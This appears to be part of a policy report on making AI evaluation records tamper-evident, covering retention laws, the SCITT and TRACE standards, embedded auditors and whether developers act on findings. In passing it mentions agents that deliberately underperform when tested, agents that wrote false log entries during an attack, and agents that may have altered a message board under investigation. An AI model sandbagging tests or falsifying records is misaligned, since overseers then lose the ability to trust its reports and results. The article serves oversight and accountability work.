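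According to PolicyRisk's summary of the new text, *New York S 8828*, large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments. They may redact sensitive details if they explain the redactions and keep the full records for five years. The summary mentions no duty to retain test results. If the law requires nothing more, a developer could keep the unredacted report and delete the transcripts it summarises. The final law also leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services could still require more, because the law gives it broad powers to make rules.

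| Rule | What the company keeps | For how long | Who may see it | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Automatic logs of a high-risk system in use | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request | None in Articles 12 or 26 |
| AI Act, documentation | Technical documentation, including test logs | Ten years | National authorities | None in Article 18 |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation and its earlier versions | Ten years | The AI Office, on request | Against unintended alterations |
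| RAISE Act, as amended | Full versions of redacted documents | Five years | The public sees the redacted versions | None in PolicyRisk's summary |

These rules do very little for readers of a published score. They mostly give authorities access to the records, so readers depend on those authorities to use it.

### Standards for a checkable record

The laws don't specify how to protect a log, so engineers have been proposing ways to do it. The most settled proposal is RFC 9943, the IETF's design for a log service that could hold the hashes in the 500-task test. The IETF calls it SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its text is stable enough for an evaluator to build on. But SCITT covers signed statements of any kind, so it doesn't specify what the record of an AI test should contain.

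The agent transcript format proposed by Birkholz and colleagues would fill part of that gap, but it has a much weaker status because it is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by posting it. Drafts last at most six months unless someone renews them. According to the notice at the top of this one, it should be cited only as "work in progress". The first version, from February 2026, was set to expire on 29 August.

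The draft aims partly to make records from tests and ordinary use comparable, so that people can notice an agent that deliberately underperforms when tested. A shared format would help, provided that developers record ordinary use in the same detail. The format can also record token counts, which exposed failures in which the test software had never called the model.

The draft is less reliable as a guide to the law. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven legal and industry frameworks and concluded that all of them require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. They cite only four in support, and the AI Act is not one of them: rules for payment cards, for cloud services sold to the US government and for audits of service companies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The phrase they quote from the Cyber Resilience Act is about lists of software components and reports of vulnerabilities.

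The paper also says Article 12 requires "precise timestamps", a phrase the article does not contain. It recommends keeping records for 12 months to meet the most common threshold, although the US government cloud rules in its own table require a total of 30 months.

The draft's engineering advice is sound. Birkholz and colleagues recommend signing each record, storing its hash so that people can check the record offline, and archiving logs in write-once storage. They also say a company should log who reads the logs, which would help when a transcript contains dangerous instructions.

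### TRACE

Another proposal, Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE), has more commercial support. It is an open specification for records of what an AI agent ran and under which policies, backed by hardware attestation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists the existing standards that TRACE combines:

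- RFC 9711, a format for attestation claims, as the envelope for the record
- RFC 9334, for the roles of attester, verifier and relying party
- SCITT, for anchoring the record in an outside log

A TRACE record links the machine's protected environment, the software, the policies in force, the data's classification and the tools the agent used. Reusing standards is sensible because a checker could verify the record partly with existing tools.

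OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, sells confidential computing. Three of TRACE's four supporters, AMD, Intel and Microsoft, sell the processors and cloud machines that a TRACE record depends on. The fourth is the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation. The companies have a commercial interest in TRACE, so readers should be wary of their claims about what the records prove. That interest doesn't make the design wrong, and companies that build the hardware are an obvious choice to write such a specification. The Linux Foundation's role may help if it gives other groups, such as evaluators and regulators, a say in later versions.

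OPAQUE cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence of the need for TRACE, correctly arguing that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. But its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, went further, saying that with wide adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." An attested recorder can prove only what it received, which in July would have included the agents' false entries. A server's owner could also forge the attestation by physically attacking the hardware.

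TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. This is weak evidence of adoption, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. An evaluator using TRACE would still need to add the parts specific to a test, especially the run manifest and the link between the transcript and the score.

### Putting an evaluator inside the company

A developer could instead let independent evaluators inspect its work. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access similar to that of employees. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI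 model is safe* (2026). NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluations.

Between the two announcements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. The developer does not own them, has no other significant business with them, and does not pay them according to what they find.
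2. Each developer takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as security or privacy.
4. The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, for instance by suing them, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
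5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Accenture's arrangement seems to fall short of the first condition. NPR reports that the firm already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and that neither company addressed the conflict in its press release. Accenture may still do careful work, but a reader who doubts Anthropic has little reason to be reassured by a firm that earns money from Anthropic's success.

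Evaluators' limited time with models is another problem. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

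### What an auditor can replace

An auditor with the access that the Forum describes would make some of the technical machinery unnecessary, at least for a reader who trusts the auditor:

| Question | What an auditor with full access can do | What technical proof can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer hide earlier runs? | Search job schedules and computing bills, and ask staff | Expose only missing runs that a manifest or log mentions |
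| Which model answered? | Inspect the system that served the test, or rerun it | Tie the answers to a hash of the weights, if the model ran in attested hardware |
| Does the score mean what the developer claims? | Read the transcripts and question the people who wrote the scorer | Nothing |
| Did someone change a transcript before the auditor arrived? | Look for a second copy | Reveal any change made after an outside log received the hash |
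| Can a reader who distrusts the auditor check the result? | Publish the evidence, if the developer allows it | Let the reader check the signatures, hashes and reports directly |

The auditor is much better placed to answer the first and third questions, where an intact record most often misleads people. Outsiders would probably learn more if a developer admitted a truly independent auditor than if it attested its sandbox workers.

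Access to the records is a poor substitute for proof on the last two questions, because a senior employee or an auditor with the same permissions who opens an altered transcript sees the altered version. METR's investigators faced this problem with the agents' message board. Even honest staff could not have told them for certain whether the agents had altered it.

None of the Forum's five conditions requires the developer to preserve its records or protect them from change. A sixth condition could add this requirement with little extra work. Every day, the developer would compute a Merkle root over all its evaluation records and give it to the auditor. The auditor would keep the root outside the company and could later use it to check any transcript for changes. An embedded auditor is well suited to this because it is there every day, whereas a visiting auditor usually arrives after the events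 it has to examine.

The arrangement would also let readers rely less on any one auditor. If the auditor published the roots, a second auditor could check the same records a year later, after the first had left or lost its funding. The Forum describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, including greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

### Does anyone act on the findings?

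Auditors and checkable records are of limited use if developers can ignore what they reveal. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. It found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company for 154 of them (86%). Government policy took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

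The researchers counted a response only if the company described it publicly and attributed it to the finding, so the 86% may include problems that companies fixed without announcing the repair or crediting the people who found them. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also signed the Forum's letter, so he has a public position on outside oversight. Even so, the figure shows that outsiders can rarely tell whether a test had any effect.

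The researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in regulated industries such as food, drugs and transport. Checkable records would make the follow-up easier. After the developer's repair, an evaluator could rerun the failed tasks under the original manifest and keep both sets of records in an outside log. Readers could then compare the results without relying on the developer's account of the fix.
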